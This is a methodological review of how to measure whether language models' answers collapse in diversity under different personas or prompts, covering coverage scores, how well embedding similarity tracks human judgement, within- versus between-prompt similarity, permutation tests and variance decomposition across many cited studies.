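Every coverage score takes its reference population as the standard. Xiao and colleagues compared personas from several countries with Americans, and argue that this makes their estimate of collapse conservative, because a global population would be harder to cover. But the mismatch could also lower a model's score for answering accurately. If a persona from Lagos answers as people in Lagos do, and they differ from Americans, the persona covers nobody in the reference. The researchers also gave Qwen3-32B profiles of the same 2,058 Americans. In a two-dimensional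 plot, the model's answers still formed separate clusters where the people's answers had spread evenly. This supports their conclusion, though such plots leave out much of the variation.

The held-out human sample should not share writers with the human sample it is compared with. Yang and colleagues' data did not record who wrote each fan fiction story, so one writer's stories could be in both samples. Those stories would probably resemble each other, which would raise the human benchmark and widen the apparent gap.

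The calculation itself also has weaknesses. *Position: All Current Generative Fidelity and Diversity Metrics are Flawed* (Räisä, van Breugel and van der Schaar, 2025) tested coverage and similar measures on artificial data for which the right result was known. Coverage fell, as it should, when a generator stopped producing some of ten types of output. But it missed a large difference in one dimension when many other dimensions were identical. It could similarly miss that personas always take the same side if they match people in topic, length and tone. All the measures also varied with the amount of real data, and Räisä and colleagues conclude that none of them can show whether a model is good in absolute terms. They are safer for comparing models under identical conditions.

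Park and Kim (2023), in *Probabilistic Precision and Recall Towards Reliable Evaluation of Generative Models*, found that coverage can change too little and then too much as the spread of the generated samples increases. It stayed at 1, then dropped to 0 once the samples moved outside the balls. Coverage can be insensitive partly because a single sample is enough to cover a ball. If 990 of 1,000 personas want a garden and the other ten each match a different group of residents, coverage can be nearly complete even though the simulated town is almost unanimous. *A Survey on Deep Learning Approaches for Tabular Data Generation* (2025) describes a refinement, clipped coverage, which counts the samples in each ball and caps each ball's contribution, so that the proportions matter too.

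Finally, the reference answers must have been written by people. Majer and colleagues could be sure of this because their Goodreads data end in 2017, before chatbots were in common use. Researchers who collect new answers can't be sure, as Schaeffer and colleagues found when they tried. Machine-written answers in the reference set would probably resemble the models' own, which would raise coverage without the models matching any more people's answers. Older data avoid this problem, but they don't contain answers to new questions, such as what a particular town should do with its empty lot.

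## Whether similarity scores match the differences people notice

All three views depend on similarity scores. The first two differ on whether a cosine of 0.8 is high, and most coverage scores depend on distances between embeddings. If cosine reflects something other than the differences people notice, all three could be wrong. Schaeffer and colleagues found that cosine was only a modest guide to whether answers shared ideas, but a language model rather than people labelled the ideas in that test. Several other studies have compared similarity scores with human judgement.

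### Differences of form and of content

Tevet and Berant (2020), in *Evaluating the Evaluation of Diversity in Natural Language Generation*, distinguished differences in form (how something is said) from differences in content (what is said). In one of their examples, the question is "So what did I miss in the first 20 minutes?" The replies "Pretty much everything" and "Nothing, really" differ in content, while "Not much" and "It was pretty dull" differ mainly in form.

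Tevet and Berant asked each crowd worker to write five replies with content as different as possible, then pick one of them and rephrase it five times. The researchers collected 200 sets for each of three tasks, and ten other workers rated how varied each set was. For every measure, the researchers found the cut-off that best separated the varied sets from the rephrased ones. Guessing would classify a set correctly half the time.

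| Sets classified correctly | Story endings | Replies to comments | Completions of three words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human ratings of the whole set | 95% | 81% | 89% |
| Mean pairwise cosine, Sentence-BERT embeddings | 90% | 79% | 81% |
| Share of distinct word sequences | 77% | 67% | 68% |

Mean pairwise cosine came within two to eight points of the human ratings, which is good evidence that it responds to content, but part of its success may come from wording. Tevet and Berant also built a larger collection and selected a subset in which the share of distinct word sequences no longer separated the two kinds of set. On this subset, the same embedding score was five to seven points less accurate than on the full collection, according to figures in *I've Seen How This Goes* (Khoriaty, Williams-King and Feng, 2026).

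Khoriaty and colleagues also found a confound in how the workers made the sets. The workers tended to choose specific, dramatic replies to rephrase, so a measure could separate the sets by how surprising the text was. The contrast between the sets is also much starker than most researchers will meet in practice. Five unrelated replies are easy to tell from five paraphrases, but two replies that describe a vegetable garden and a garden with benches fall in between.

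In a separate test, Tevet and Berant had a language model write the sets at different temperatures. For replies to comments, temperature had a rank correlation of 0.89 with the share of distinct word sequences and 0.81 with people's ratings of whole sets. Tevet and Berant concluded that temperature mostly changes form. The average of people's ratings of pairs had a lower correlation with temperature, 0.74. A mean over pairs, such as B, may therefore miss something that people notice in a whole set, although this test is weak evidence about content because it mostly varied form.

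In pilot tests, people rated low-quality sets of answers as less varied, so Tevet and Berant had raters judge quality separately and then ignore it when rating variety. Automatic diversity scores, by contrast, can be higher for low-quality sets, as *Evaluating the Evaluation of Diversity in Commonsense Generation* (2025) also notes.

### Human ratings of model answers

In *Estimating LLM Consistency*, Wu, Lin and colleagues (2025) had one of three small open models answer each of 50 reading-comprehension questions and 50 real chatbot requests ten times. Then 2,976 people each rated five pairs of answers for similarity in meaning on a six-point scale, with at least five people rating each pair. Agreement was moderate, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.72, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would give. The researchers had first dropped the highest and lowest rating of each pair,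 which raises agreement.

Across all pairs, the rank correlation with human ratings was 0.75 for an embedding score and 0.74 for BLEU, which only counts shared word sequences. Both correlated much more strongly with the ratings on reading questions than on chatbot requests. For example, the embedding score's correlation for the Llama model's answers was 0.91 on reading questions and 0.70 on requests. Across the three models and four measures, correlations on requests ranged from 0.51 to 0.70.

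Even these correlations may overstate how well the scores match people's judgments, because each one pools many questions. A score can correlate well partly by separating questions that always get the same answer from questions that get many different ones. Cross-prompt comparisons keep the question fixed, so the correlation among answers to a single question would be more relevant.

*NOVELTYBENCH* (Zhang, Diddee and colleagues, 2025) treats two answers as different if someone who has seen one would probably benefit from seeing the other. Otherwise, they are *functionally equivalent*. For example, a story with the same plot and new character names is equivalent to the original. The researchers labelled 1,100 pairs of answers by this rule and trained a classifier on 1,000 of them. The classifier agreed with their labels on 79 of the remaining 100 pairs.

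The classifier counts the different answers in a set by sorting them into groups one at a time, as Kuhn and colleagues' entailment method does. Out of ten answers, GPT-4o gave an average of 3.9 different ones, Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave 2.8, and a Llama model with only one billion parameters gave 7.7.

Errors add up in this procedure because each answer goes through several comparisons. If the classifier wrongly and independently matched one in five pairs of different answers, it would sort ten answers that all differ into only about 5.5 groups on average. Wrongly splitting equivalent answers would raise the count. The ranking of models is therefore more trustworthy than the counts, provided the classifier makes similar errors on every model's answers.

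### What distorts cosine similarity

Two different texts can have a high cosine similarity because a few numbers in an embedding are large for almost every text. Suppose the embedding of a garden proposal is (10, 1, 0) and that of a market proposal is (10, 0, 1). Their cosine similarity is 100/101, or about 0.99. Without the first number, it would be 0.

*Embedding Cosine Measures Text Length Before It Measures Homogenization* (Liu and Shu, 2026) reports an extreme case of this among Reddit comments. In embeddings from DeBERTa, a language model not trained to compare sentences, one direction accounted for 92.5 percent of the total squared length, and random pairs of comments had a mean cosine of 0.92. With mpnet, which was trained for sentence similarity, the figures were 12.6 percent and 0.11.

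Length can also change the score. Liu and Shu cut 20,000 comments to their first 10, 20, 40, 80 or 150 words, which kept each comment's author and topic the same. As the length increased from 10 to 150 words, the mean cosine similarity rose from 0.904 to 0.968 with DeBERTa. It stayed between 0.125 and 0.151 with mpnet, but rose from 0.452 to 0.612 with BGE, which is also trained for sentence similarity. If a persona changes the length of answers, the size of the effect on B therefore depends on the embedding model.

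The effect of text length on similarity scores probably does not explain away the main results on homogenisation. Liu and Shu reviewed 31 studies, 14 of which compared texts from a single period using sentence-similarity models or commercial embedding services, and considered none of those 14 to be at risk. The risk was greater in studies that followed texts over time, because people's posts get longer or shorter. One such study found that conservative Reddit users' comments, unlike liberal users', became more alike after late 2022. When Liu and Shu replaced every comment with a random one of similar length, 81 percent of the difference between the groups remained, which suggests that length accounted for most of it.

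The same check would work for personas and needs no new embeddings. A researcher can replace each answer with one of similar length, drawn from all the personas' answers to the same question, and recalculate W and B. Any gap that remains between W and B comes from length.

A common correction for dominant directions is to subtract the average embedding from each text's embedding and rescale the result to length 1, but this can create a new error. Liu and Shu applied it to an experiment in which stories written with an AI's suggestion were more alike than stories written without one. After the correction, the assisted stories scored as less alike than the others. Their embeddings were closer to the average, so subtracting it left only small remainders, and rescaling magnified the differences among them.

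Writing style affects similarity scores separately from content. If the farmer argues for a garden in blunt sentences and the nurse argues for the same garden in rhyming verse, their cosine similarity may fall even though they agree. When two personas disagree but both write in the same polite assistant's voice, the score may overstate how similar their proposals are.

A claim and its negation can get a high similarity score. "The town should build a garden" and "The town should not build a garden" share a topic and six of seven distinct words. An embedding that mainly reflects topic will place them close together, so the score may not separate opponents of the garden from supporters. An entailment classifier is better suited to this case because it has a separate label for contradiction. None of the validation studies described here isolates negation, so they don't show how large the error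 is with current embedding models.

Embeddings can also give too much weight to details. *StructSim* (Yang, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of two ways to wash clothes with less water that both use microbubbles but work differently. In one, the bubbles stick to the dirt and float it away. In the other, ultrasound shakes the bubbles until they knock the dirt loose.

Yang and colleagues gave 12 engineers sets of three ideas, an original and two variants, and asked which variant was closer to the original. In 233 sets, a majority of the engineers favoured one variant. The embedding model that Jiang and colleagues used in *Artificial Hivemind* agreed with the majority 52 percent of the time, barely better than chance. Yang and colleagues' own method has a language model split each idea into its purpose, mechanism and implementation, and then compares the parts. It agreed with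 the majority 87 percent of the time.

The researchers designed many of the sets to be difficult, so the 52 percent is not an estimate for ordinary answers. The embedding model was right on 34 of the 36 sets in which only one variant kept the original mechanism and both changed the implementation. It was right on only 1 of the 35 sets in which both variants kept the mechanism and only one kept the implementation. Guessing would get about half of those 35 right, so something about the variants, perhaps their wording, must have consistently led the model to the wrong choice.

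A second experiment is closer to how people use diversity scores. The researchers started with 40 ideas and added ten from a pool of 60, selecting them once by embedding distance and once by their own method. The engineers rated how new the added ideas were from 1 to 5. Ideas selected by embedding distance averaged 2.1, while those selected by the researchers' method averaged 3.4. Ideas can therefore be far apart in embedding space because of differences that experts consider minor, and such differences could also produce a high coverability score.

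### Language models as judges and the definition of a difference

A language model can read two proposals and decide whether they share an idea, without relying on the geometry of embeddings. But Yang and colleagues point out that judge models favour text like their own and may give a different result when someone repeats the run or reorders the items. They also tried telling a judge to consider purpose, mechanism and implementation, but it did not show the same advantage as their structured method.

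Judges also need to know which differences count. Jain, Lanchantin and colleagues (2026), in *Task-Dependent Evaluation of LLM Output Homogenization*, argue that this depends on the task. They call a difference *functional* if a user would find it meaningful for that task, and they define it separately for eight kinds of task, including these five:

| Task | Example | Meaningful difference |
|---|---|---|
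| One correct answer | The largest Spanish-speaking country | None |
| Several correct answers | Any Spanish-speaking country | Another correct country |
| Mathematical problem | The number of divisors of 196 | Another method with the same result |
| Creative writing | A riddle | Tone, genre, theme or structure |
| Advice or opinion | A good Mother's Day gift | Another view |

Two proofs of the same result should agree on the result but may differ in method, while two stories should differ in plot. A low cosine similarity between two proofs may come from a new method or from a wrong answer, and the score alone cannot distinguish them.

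To test these definitions, Jain and colleagues had 22 people judge whether the answers in 105 pairs from GPT-4o were meaningfully different. Half the people used their own sense of what that meant, and the other half received the definition for the task. The two groups' majority judgements correlated at 0.90, so the definitions largely match the differences people notice on their own.

The researchers then compared automatic measures with the majority judgment of the people who had no definitions. Embedding distance correlated with that judgment at 0.78, and vocabulary differences at 0.63. Three language models that received the definitions scored between 0.90 and 0.94. Embeddings did worst on questions with one correct answer, at 0.43, and reached 0.79 on both creative writing and requests for advice. This is mildly reassuring for research on homogenisation, which mostly uses open-ended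 questions.

The judges' advantage is less clear for creative writing, where one judge reached 0.87 but the other two reached 0.74 and 0.67, below the embeddings. These differences are uncertain because there were only 15 pairs for each kind of task, but they show that the choice of judge can matter. The study also left out mathematical problems because the participants lacked the necessary training, so it does not test the claim about proofs.

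A similarity measure that matches people's judgements in one study may not match them in another. The NoveltyBench classifier was trained on human labels, but its correlation with these participants' judgements was only 0.60 overall and 0.13 on questions with several correct answers.

When a model answers the same question under different prompts, the differences that matter depend on the prompts as well as the task. If the task is to recommend a use for an empty lot, a persona with other values may have reason to recommend something else, but an instruction to write in short sentences should change only the wording. The same cosine similarity between two answers could therefore be too high for the persona and too low for the style instruction.

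### Prompts whose order is known

Yu, Jabbar and colleagues (2025), in *Generation space size*, test measures of diversity without using human ratings. A prompt's *generation space* is the set of different answers a model might give to it. It is often clear which of two prompts allows more answers, even when it is hard to say how many each allows. "Name a river" allows more than "Name a river in Brazil", and a choice among six colours allows more than a choice between two. The researchers wrote 9,300 such pairs and had five small models answer each prompt ten times. A measure is right about a pair if it scores the answers to the broader prompt as more diverse.

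Versions of EigenScore did best. EigenScore estimates the volume that the answers fill in an embedding space, using the log determinant of their covariance matrix. A set of answers scores highly only if it spreads in many directions. One version, which uses a separate embedding model, was right on 59 to 75 percent of pairs, depending on which model wrote the answers. A measure based on shared words was right on 52 to 67 percent. Semantic entropy, which groups answers by two-way entailment, was right on 48 to 58 percent, about the same as guessing. Yu and colleagues did not test mean pairwise cosine, so their benchmark provides no direct evidence about B.

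A measure can fail to order two prompts correctly because of the model's answers rather than a flaw in the measure. If a model always answers "the Amazon" to both river prompts, an accurate measure will score them the same. Yu and colleagues assume that such cases are rare enough for the results to be informative. Because of these cases, the benchmark is more useful for comparing measures on the same model than for judging how accurate any of them is. It also tests whether a measure responds to the number of possible answers, not whether people would notice the differences between those answers.

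### Scoring answers by how predictable they are

Khoriaty and colleagues propose a measure that needs neither embeddings nor a judge. It uses a base model, a text predictor without assistant training, which reads the question and then the answers one after another. If the answers repeat an idea, the earlier ones make the later ones easier to predict. The surprise of the k-th answer, in bits per byte of text, is

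$$a_k = -\frac{1}{\|r_k\|}\log_2 \theta(r_k \mid r_1,\dots,r_{k-1},p)$$

where θ is the probability that the base model gives to answer $r_k$ after reading the prompt p and the earlier answers, and $\|r_k\|$ is the answer's length in bytes. The researchers average this over many random orders. The last value, $a_n$, is the surprise that remains after the model has read all the other answers.

Random characters would remain surprising however many answers the model had read, so the formula also includes a coherence term. If $\bar h$ is the average surprise per byte when the model reads each answer on its own, the full score, called the *Decan metric*, is

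$$D = 2^{-\bar h} \times a_n$$

In an invented example, two sets of sensible answers have an average surprise of 1 bit per byte when each answer is read alone, so their coherence is 0.5. In the repetitive set, reading the other answers lowers the surprise to 0.2, and D is 0.10. In the varied set, the surprise falls only to 0.8, and D is 0.40. A set of random characters might stay at 6 bits per byte with or without the other answers, which gives a coherence of 1/64 and a D of about 0.09.

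The Decan metric did worse than Sentence-BERT embeddings in all nine comparisons on Tevet and Berant's tests. Its best accuracy was 85 percent, against 90 percent for the embeddings, even though Khoriaty and colleagues had chosen its formula after seeing its results on these tests.

The formula was chosen before it was applied to the training stages of OLMo 2, an open language model. Its mean score fell from 0.48 for the base model to 0.28 for the finished assistant, and embedding and vocabulary measures also showed a loss of diversity. This strengthens the evidence that assistant training makes repeated answers more alike, because the result does not depend on the geometry of embeddings.

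The metric has its own weaknesses. In a test on artificial sets with one base model, scrambled text built from several templates scored 0.29, while coherent text with three distinct ideas scored only 0.19. Surprise per byte also falls as an answer gets longer, so the researchers cut the OLMo 2 answers to equal lengths and dropped 111 of the 300 prompts because their answers were too short. Shared phrasing also makes answers predictable, so the metric doesn't cleanly separate form from content.

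A base model may help address the objection that answers are similar because they share a question. The model is given the question first, so its predictions already reflect anything it can infer from the question alone. Any further improvement in its predictions when it is also given the other answers reflects what the answers share beyond that. A researcher could measure how much the farmer's answer helps a base model predict the nurse's, and compare this with how much a second answer from the nurse would help.

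### A study that could settle the dispute

None of these studies had people compare one model's answers to the same question under different personas. A study that could decide between the views would collect such answers to a range of open questions, along with repeated answers under one persona and answers written by people, all of similar length. The researchers would sample pairs from the whole range of cosine values. Raters who did not know the sources would make separate judgments about whether the two answers made the same proposal, took the same side and used a similar style.

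This would show, for each question, how often pairs of answers at a given cosine similarity share an idea. If nearly all pairs of model answers above 0.8 made the same proposal, while people's answers to the same questions seldom did, the case for collapse would be much stronger. If many pairs above 0.8 made different proposals, the threshold would be misleading, as the estimated floor of 0.70 to 0.72 already suggests.

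A researcher could first run a cheaper test that needs no raters. They would ask a model to argue for the garden in two very different styles, and then to argue for and against it in the same style. If the similarity score tracks proposals, it should be higher for the two arguments for the garden than for the arguments for and against it. If it isn't, B for that question reflects how the personas write more than what they want.

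## Whether the differences come from the prompt or from chance

A model's answers to a single prompt vary, so its answers under two personas would differ somewhat even if it ignored both personas. A similarity function that tracked proposals perfectly still could not separate this random variation from the effect of the prompts. To do that, a researcher has to compare B with W.

### Two models with the same score

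Suppose two models both have a B of 0.83 on the question about the empty lot, and so the same coverability score of 0.17. One is noisy, with a W of 0.84, and the other is steady, with a W of 0.95.

| | Noisy model | Steady model |
|---|---|---|
| B | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| Coverability score, 1 − B | 0.17 | 0.17 |
| W | 0.84 | 0.95 |
| From repetition, 1 − W | 0.16 | 0.05 |
| From the prompts, W − B | 0.01 | 0.12 |
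| Prompts' share of the score | 6% | 71% |

The noisy model would score 0.16 even if the researcher used only one persona, so changing the persona adds almost nothing to its score. The steady model gives nearly the same answer each time it plays the farmer and a clearly different one when it plays the nurse.

### What the gap measures

The gap between W and B has a simple geometric meaning. Let $\mu_k$ be the average embedding of the answers a model would give under prompt k if someone asked it endlessly. For embeddings of length 1, cosine similarity is just the dot product, and the expected dot product of two independent answers is the dot product of their averages. Therefore

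$$\mathbb{E}[W] = \frac{1}{K}\sum_k \|\mu_k\|^2, \qquad \mathbb{E}[B] = \frac{2}{K(K-1)}\sum_{k<l} \mu_k\cdot\mu_l$$

The squared distance between two prompts' averages is $\|\mu_k\|^2 + \|\mu_l\|^2 - 2\mu_k\cdot\mu_l$. Over all pairs of prompts, the first two terms average 2E[W] and the last averages 2E[B]. Dividing by two gives

$$\mathbb{E}[W-B] = \frac{1}{2}\cdot\frac{2}{K(K-1)}\sum_{k<l}\|\mu_k-\mu_l\|^2$$

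The expected gap is half the average squared distance between the prompts' mean vectors. It can't be negative, so a negative measured gap comes from chance.

The gap depends only on averages, so it can miss real differences. The farmer's answers might be split evenly between a garden and a market, and the nurse's between a playground and a car park. If both pairs have the same midpoint in embedding space, the expected gap is zero, even though the two personas never give the same answer.

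In *Breaking Homogeneity*, Moon, Cho and colleagues (2026) call essentially the same gap "separation". They asked Gemma-4-31B, an open model, questions from Infinity-Chat under five randomly chosen personas and found a separation of 0.068.

### Shuffling the labels

A gap of 0.01 could easily arise by luck. If the prompts have no effect, it doesn't matter which answer carries which prompt's label, and a researcher can use this to test the gap:

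1. Draw n answers under each of the K prompts and calculate W − B.
2. Pool the answers and deal them at random into K groups of n.
3. Calculate W − B again for the shuffled groups. This needs no new answers or embeddings.
4. Repeat the shuffle R times, and count the c shuffles that give a gap at least as large as the real one.
5. Report (1 + c)/(1 + R) as the p-value, roughly the probability of such a large gap if the prompts had no effect.

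The test needs more than one answer to each prompt. With only one, W can't be computed and every shuffle gives the same B. With two answers to each of three prompts, there are only 15 ways to divide the six answers into pairs, so the p-value can't fall below 1/15, or about 0.067, even if the true pairing gives the largest gap. With three answers to each prompt, there are 280 possible groupings, and the p-value can be as low as 1/280, or about 0.004.

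Small samples also inflate the share of variation that prompts appear to explain. Even if the prompts have no effect, the group averages differ by chance. With K prompts and n answers per prompt, these differences make up (K − 1)/(Kn − 1) of the total variation on average. That is 40 percent for three prompts with two answers each, and 100 percent for any number of prompts with one answer each. W − B doesn't have this bias because it never compares an answer with itself. *The Unsampled Truth* (2026) reports explained shares, which it calculates from pairwise distances, but it uses 3,125 prompt combinations for every model and question, so chance adds very little.

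Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar (2025), in *Statistical Hypothesis Testing for Auditing Robustness in Language Models*, used a shuffling test to check whether personas change a model's answers. They asked a healthcare question with and without an instruction such as "Act as a doctor". They then compared the distribution of similarities among the answers given without the instruction to the distribution of similarities between those answers and the persona answers, rather than comparing two averages. They expected four medical roles to have little effect on the answers and four other roles, including a comedian and a child, to change them.

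For GPT-4, none of the medical roles had a significant effect, but the comedian and a reviewer of scientific papers did. For Gemma-2-9B, only three medical roles had significant effects. Rauba and colleagues conclude that smaller models respond less sensibly to roles, though the small Llama-3.1-8B matched their expectations at least as well as GPT-4 did. They also warn that a non-significant result means only that the test found no shift with this similarity function.

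A significant result can also mislead, because a large enough sample makes even trivial effects significant. Acharyya, Priebe and Helm (2025), in *Testing for LLM response differences*, asked a Llama model whether the statistician R. A. Fisher was great. It said yes 87.0 percent of the time when they wrote "RA Fisher" and 94.8 percent when they wrote "R.A. Fisher". With 168,700 answers to each version, this difference was far beyond chance, even though the full stops don't change the meaning of the question.

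### One answer at temperature zero

Some researchers avoid repeated sampling by setting the temperature to zero, which makes the model choose the most likely word every time. Repeated answers are then almost identical, so W is close to 1 and the whole coverability score seems to come from the prompts.

Suppose the farmer proposes a garden 51 percent of the time and a market 49 percent, while the nurse does the reverse. Answers with the same proposal have a similarity of 1, and answers with different proposals have a similarity of 0.7. Under ordinary sampling, the average similarity within a persona (W) and between personas (B) are both about 0.85, with a gap of about 0.0001. If the proposal depends on a single word, then at temperature zero the farmer always proposes a garden and the nurse always proposes a market. W becomes 1 and B becomes 0.7, so a negligible difference becomes a gap of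 0.3. Temperature zero can also hide a large difference. If the farmer proposes a garden 51 percent of the time and the nurse 99 percent, both always propose one at temperature zero.

A study that draws one answer per prompt at a higher temperature counts random variation as an effect of the prompt. *Brittlebench* (2026), a study of sensitivity to prompts, describes its estimate of the prompt's share as an upper bound for this reason. *Assessing the Reliability of Persona-Conditioned LLMs as Synthetic Survey Respondents* used one answer per persona and question at a temperature of 0.3, and acknowledges that it did not estimate how much the answers would vary over reruns or paraphrases.

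### Paraphrases as a further control

Repeated answers show how much a model varies under one exact wording. But the farmer and nurse prompts differ in wording as well as in meaning, and the Fisher example shows that wording alone can matter. A researcher can write several paraphrases of each persona and calculate P, the mean similarity of answers under different wordings of the same persona. The score then has three parts:

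$$1 - B = (1-W) + (W-P) + (P-B)$$

The three parts measure random variation, the effect of wording, and the effect of the persona. If P were 0.90 for the steady model, they would be 0.05, 0.05 and 0.07 respectively, so wording would account for nearly half of its gap of 0.12. In Jiang and colleagues' test with paraphrased questions, the drop from W to P was 0.04.

To test the persona separately from its wording, the researcher should also change the shuffling test, keeping all the answers to one wording together and shuffling the wordings among the personas. With two wordings for each of three personas, there are again only 15 possible groupings, however many answers the researcher collects.

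The paraphrases must mean the same thing. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) requires prompt variants to keep the same task, inserted content, answer format, level of reasoning and scoring method. By a similar standard, "You farm for a living" is a fair paraphrase of "You are a farmer", but "You are a struggling farmer" is not.

*Same Facts, Different Remedy* (Priest, 2026) shows how much this control can matter. Two language models rewrote consumer complaints in 36 styles meant to suggest writers of different ages, places, levels of education and social positions. A third model then estimated how likely each remedy was. Style effects that appeared in both sets of rewrites accounted for only 1.6 percent of the variation among versions of a complaint. Most of the rest came from which model had done the rewriting, the particular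 paraphrase, the order of the options and random noise. The persona was in the input here rather than in a conditioning prompt, but a study with one rewrite per style could likewise have mistakenly attributed all of this variation to the persona.

### How much prompts explain depends on the outcome

Other studies have divided up the variation in numerical scores instead of embeddings. In *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks*, Haase, Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models for uses of a plastic bottle, with 10 prompts and 100 responses to each. They counted the ideas in each response and scored its originality with an automated system.

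| Source of variation | Originality | Number of ideas |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | 36.43% | 4.22% |
| Model | 40.94% | 51.25% |
| Repeated sampling | 10.56% | 33.70% |
| Prompt and model in combination | 12.07% | 10.83% |

The model mattered slightly more than the prompt for originality, and far more for the number of ideas. But B describes one model at a time, so the calculation has to exclude differences between models. Within a model, prompts account for about 82 percent of the variation in originality and 31 percent of the variation in the number of ideas.

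The 82 percent is for originality averaged over all the ideas in a response, about 48 per response, so much of the randomness had already cancelled out. Two responses can also be equally original without sharing any ideas. So even 82 percent doesn't mean that prompts largely determined the ideas.

In *Stable Personas* (2026), Gonnermann-Müller, Haase and colleagues found a much larger effect. Seven models filled in an ADHD questionnaire, either with no persona or while playing a person with low, moderate or high levels of ADHD symptoms. The researchers wrote each persona in three wordings and ran each model 50 times with each wording. The persona explained 92.3 percent of the variation in questionnaire scores, the wording 0.5 percent, and the model 0.3 percent. When other language models rated the characters from a short account of a workday, the persona explained 89.5 percent of the variation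 in ratings.

The questionnaire measured the same symptoms that the personas specified, and the average scores covered most of its 0-to-36 scale, from 1.2 for the low persona to 29.0 for the high one. By contrast, none of Haase and colleagues' prompts specified a number of ideas, so it isn't surprising that they hardly affected that number. An embedding of the whole answer reflects both what the persona specifies and features such as length, tone and choice of examples, on which the persona may have little influence.

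Wording also affected the scores more than its tiny share suggests. The moderate persona averaged 21.1 when the prompt described the symptoms in words and 15.1 when it gave them as numerical ratings. For the high persona, the numerical version gave the higher score, 30.1 against 28.2. The analysis estimated one overall effect for each wording, so these opposite effects partly cancelled. The six-point difference for the moderate persona also looks small beside the 28 points between the low and high personas.

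A large share isn't always desirable, either. Suchecki and Florès (2026), in *Answering the persona, not the person*, gave two models the attributes of 14,000 survey respondents. The attributes explained 70 and 73 percent of the variation in the models' answers to attitude questions, but only 19 percent of the variation in the respondents' own answers. A model that consistently gives the same answer when prompted as a farmer has a high W and a clear gap, but its answers vary too little because real farmers disagree with each other.

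Counting the same behaviour differently can reverse a result. *Disentangling Models from Personas in Heterogeneous LLM Simulations* (2026) measured how many responses simulated users received on a social network. In networks that mixed two models, the persona seemed to affect a user's total responses more than the model did, largely because personas affected how often users posted. For responses per post, the model explained 10.2 percent of the variation and the persona 8.6 percent.

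### Purpose, wording and instability

Kunievsky and Evans (2025), in *Measuring (a Sufficient) World Model in LLMs*, separated all three sources of variation in one design. For each of 15 practical questions, they chose three values of a key detail, such as the user's income in a question about tax. They made 50 paraphrases by translating the question through two other languages and back into English, and drew 50 answers to each version. With v as the number in an answer, I as the purpose and p as the exact prompt, the total variance is

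$$\mathrm{Var}(v) = \mathrm{Var}(\mathbb{E}[v\mid I]) + \mathbb{E}[\mathrm{Var}(\mathbb{E}[v\mid p]\mid I)] + \mathbb{E}[\mathrm{Var}(v\mid p)]$$

The terms are the variation due to purpose (P − B), wording (W − P) and instability (1 − W). For the largest model tested, which has 70 billion parameters, their shares differed greatly from question to question.

| Question, with the detail that changed | Purpose | Wording | Instability |
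|---|---|---|---|
| Federal tax owed (income) | 93.3% | 0.3% | 6.5% |
| Trucks needed for a move (number of boxes) | 80.5% | 2.3% | 17.3% |
| Length of a delivery route (number of stops) | 48.2% | 7.7% | 44.1% |
| Travel time to Sydney (starting city) | 0.1% | 9.2% | 90.7% |

Overall, instability was the largest share for all five models. Larger models tended to have a higher purpose share. On the question about trucks, the purpose share was only 2.4 percent for a model with 8 billion parameters, which barely changed its estimate when the number of boxes rose.

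A low purpose share is a fault only if the correct answers differ. Cities that are all about a day's journey from Sydney should get similar travel times. Similarly, a farmer and a nurse may have no reason to disagree about some questions, and a gap near zero is correct for those questions.

### Prompts with irrelevant content

Even a gap that exceeds both random variation and the effect of paraphrasing doesn't show that the model used the prompt's meaning. In *Spurious Prompts*, Batorski, Pourhadi and colleagues (2026) searched for prompts unrelated to a task that still changed a model's answers. One language model wrote candidates about unrelated rituals, characters or styles. A filter removed any that used words related to the task, and the search repeatedly rewrote the most effective ones.

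With these prompts, a model with 27 billion parameters solved 92 percent of a set of school mathematics problems, compared with 83 percent when the prompt asked it to reason step by step. Other prompts, on the theme of coming first, made the model choose option A on 99.7 percent of a set of hard science questions, compared with 92.2 percent for a direct order to pick the first answer. Gibberish raised accuracy on the science questions about as much as readable irrelevant prompts did, but it made the model choose option A only 57 percent of the time.

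These prompts came from a deliberate search, so the results don't show that a typical irrelevant sentence has such large effects. The largest model had 27 billion parameters, and bigger ones may behave differently. But the shuffling test would detect an irrelevant prompt like these just as readily as a persona the model had understood, so a useful control is to replace the personas with unrelated text of the same length and recalculate W − B. In Murthy and colleagues' experiment, unrelated text increased diversity more than personas did.

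Gibberish needs more care as a control because the model can copy it into the answers. When Moon and colleagues replaced the content words of personas with invented ones, the model suggested using an object to "shield from *nasnorn* rain". The invented word moved the answer's embedding away from the others without adding an idea, so the researchers deleted such words before measuring anything.

### Dependence on the set of prompts

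B also depends on which prompts the researcher chose. Near-duplicates tend to raise B and shrink the gap between W and B. If nine more nurses who answer just as the first one does join the farmer, the nurse and the shopkeeper of the original example, B rises from 0.77 to 0.82, W falls from 0.86 to 0.845, and the gap shrinks from 0.09 to 0.02, although the model hasn't changed.

Large collections of personas can contain many near-duplicates. Moon and colleagues calculated a Vendi score of 10.4 for a pool of 997 personas. Features common to all the descriptions lower that score, but the pool was still far less varied than its size suggests. Adding detail may not make personas more distinct. *How Well Do Large Language Models Capture Human Personality?* (2026) reports that richer descriptions can bring the embeddings of different personas closer together.

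When Moon and colleagues replaced the five random personas with five that an algorithm had evolved to be unlike each other, separation on Infinity-Chat rose from 0.068 to 0.126. Across 14 ways of choosing personas, sets that were more spread out tended to produce more varied answers, with a correlation of 0.55 on Infinity-Chat and 0.40 on a task about unusual uses for objects. With so few sets, the second correlation could easily be due to chance.

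A researcher can also make prompts appear to have a large effect by choosing ones that demand different answers. In *LLM-Generated Counterfactual Stress Scenarios for Portfolio Risk Simulation via Hybrid Prompt-RAG Pipeline* (2025), the prompt explained about 87 percent of the variation in one model's financial scenarios, a figure the paper describes as inflated by design. The prompt explained 40 percent for a second model, partly because that model's answers to the same prompt varied four to seven times as much as the first model's. The prompts could therefore have had the same absolute effect on both models, which is a reason to report W − B as well as its share of the score.

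Drawing a thousand answers from each of three personas would measure those three very precisely but give little information about a fourth. To find out how much the result depends on the choice of personas, a researcher can merge near-duplicate personas before looking at any answers, then recalculate W and B, leaving out each remaining persona in turn. Two models' scores are comparable only if both models received the same prompts.

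## Whether the answers differ in the way the prompts asked

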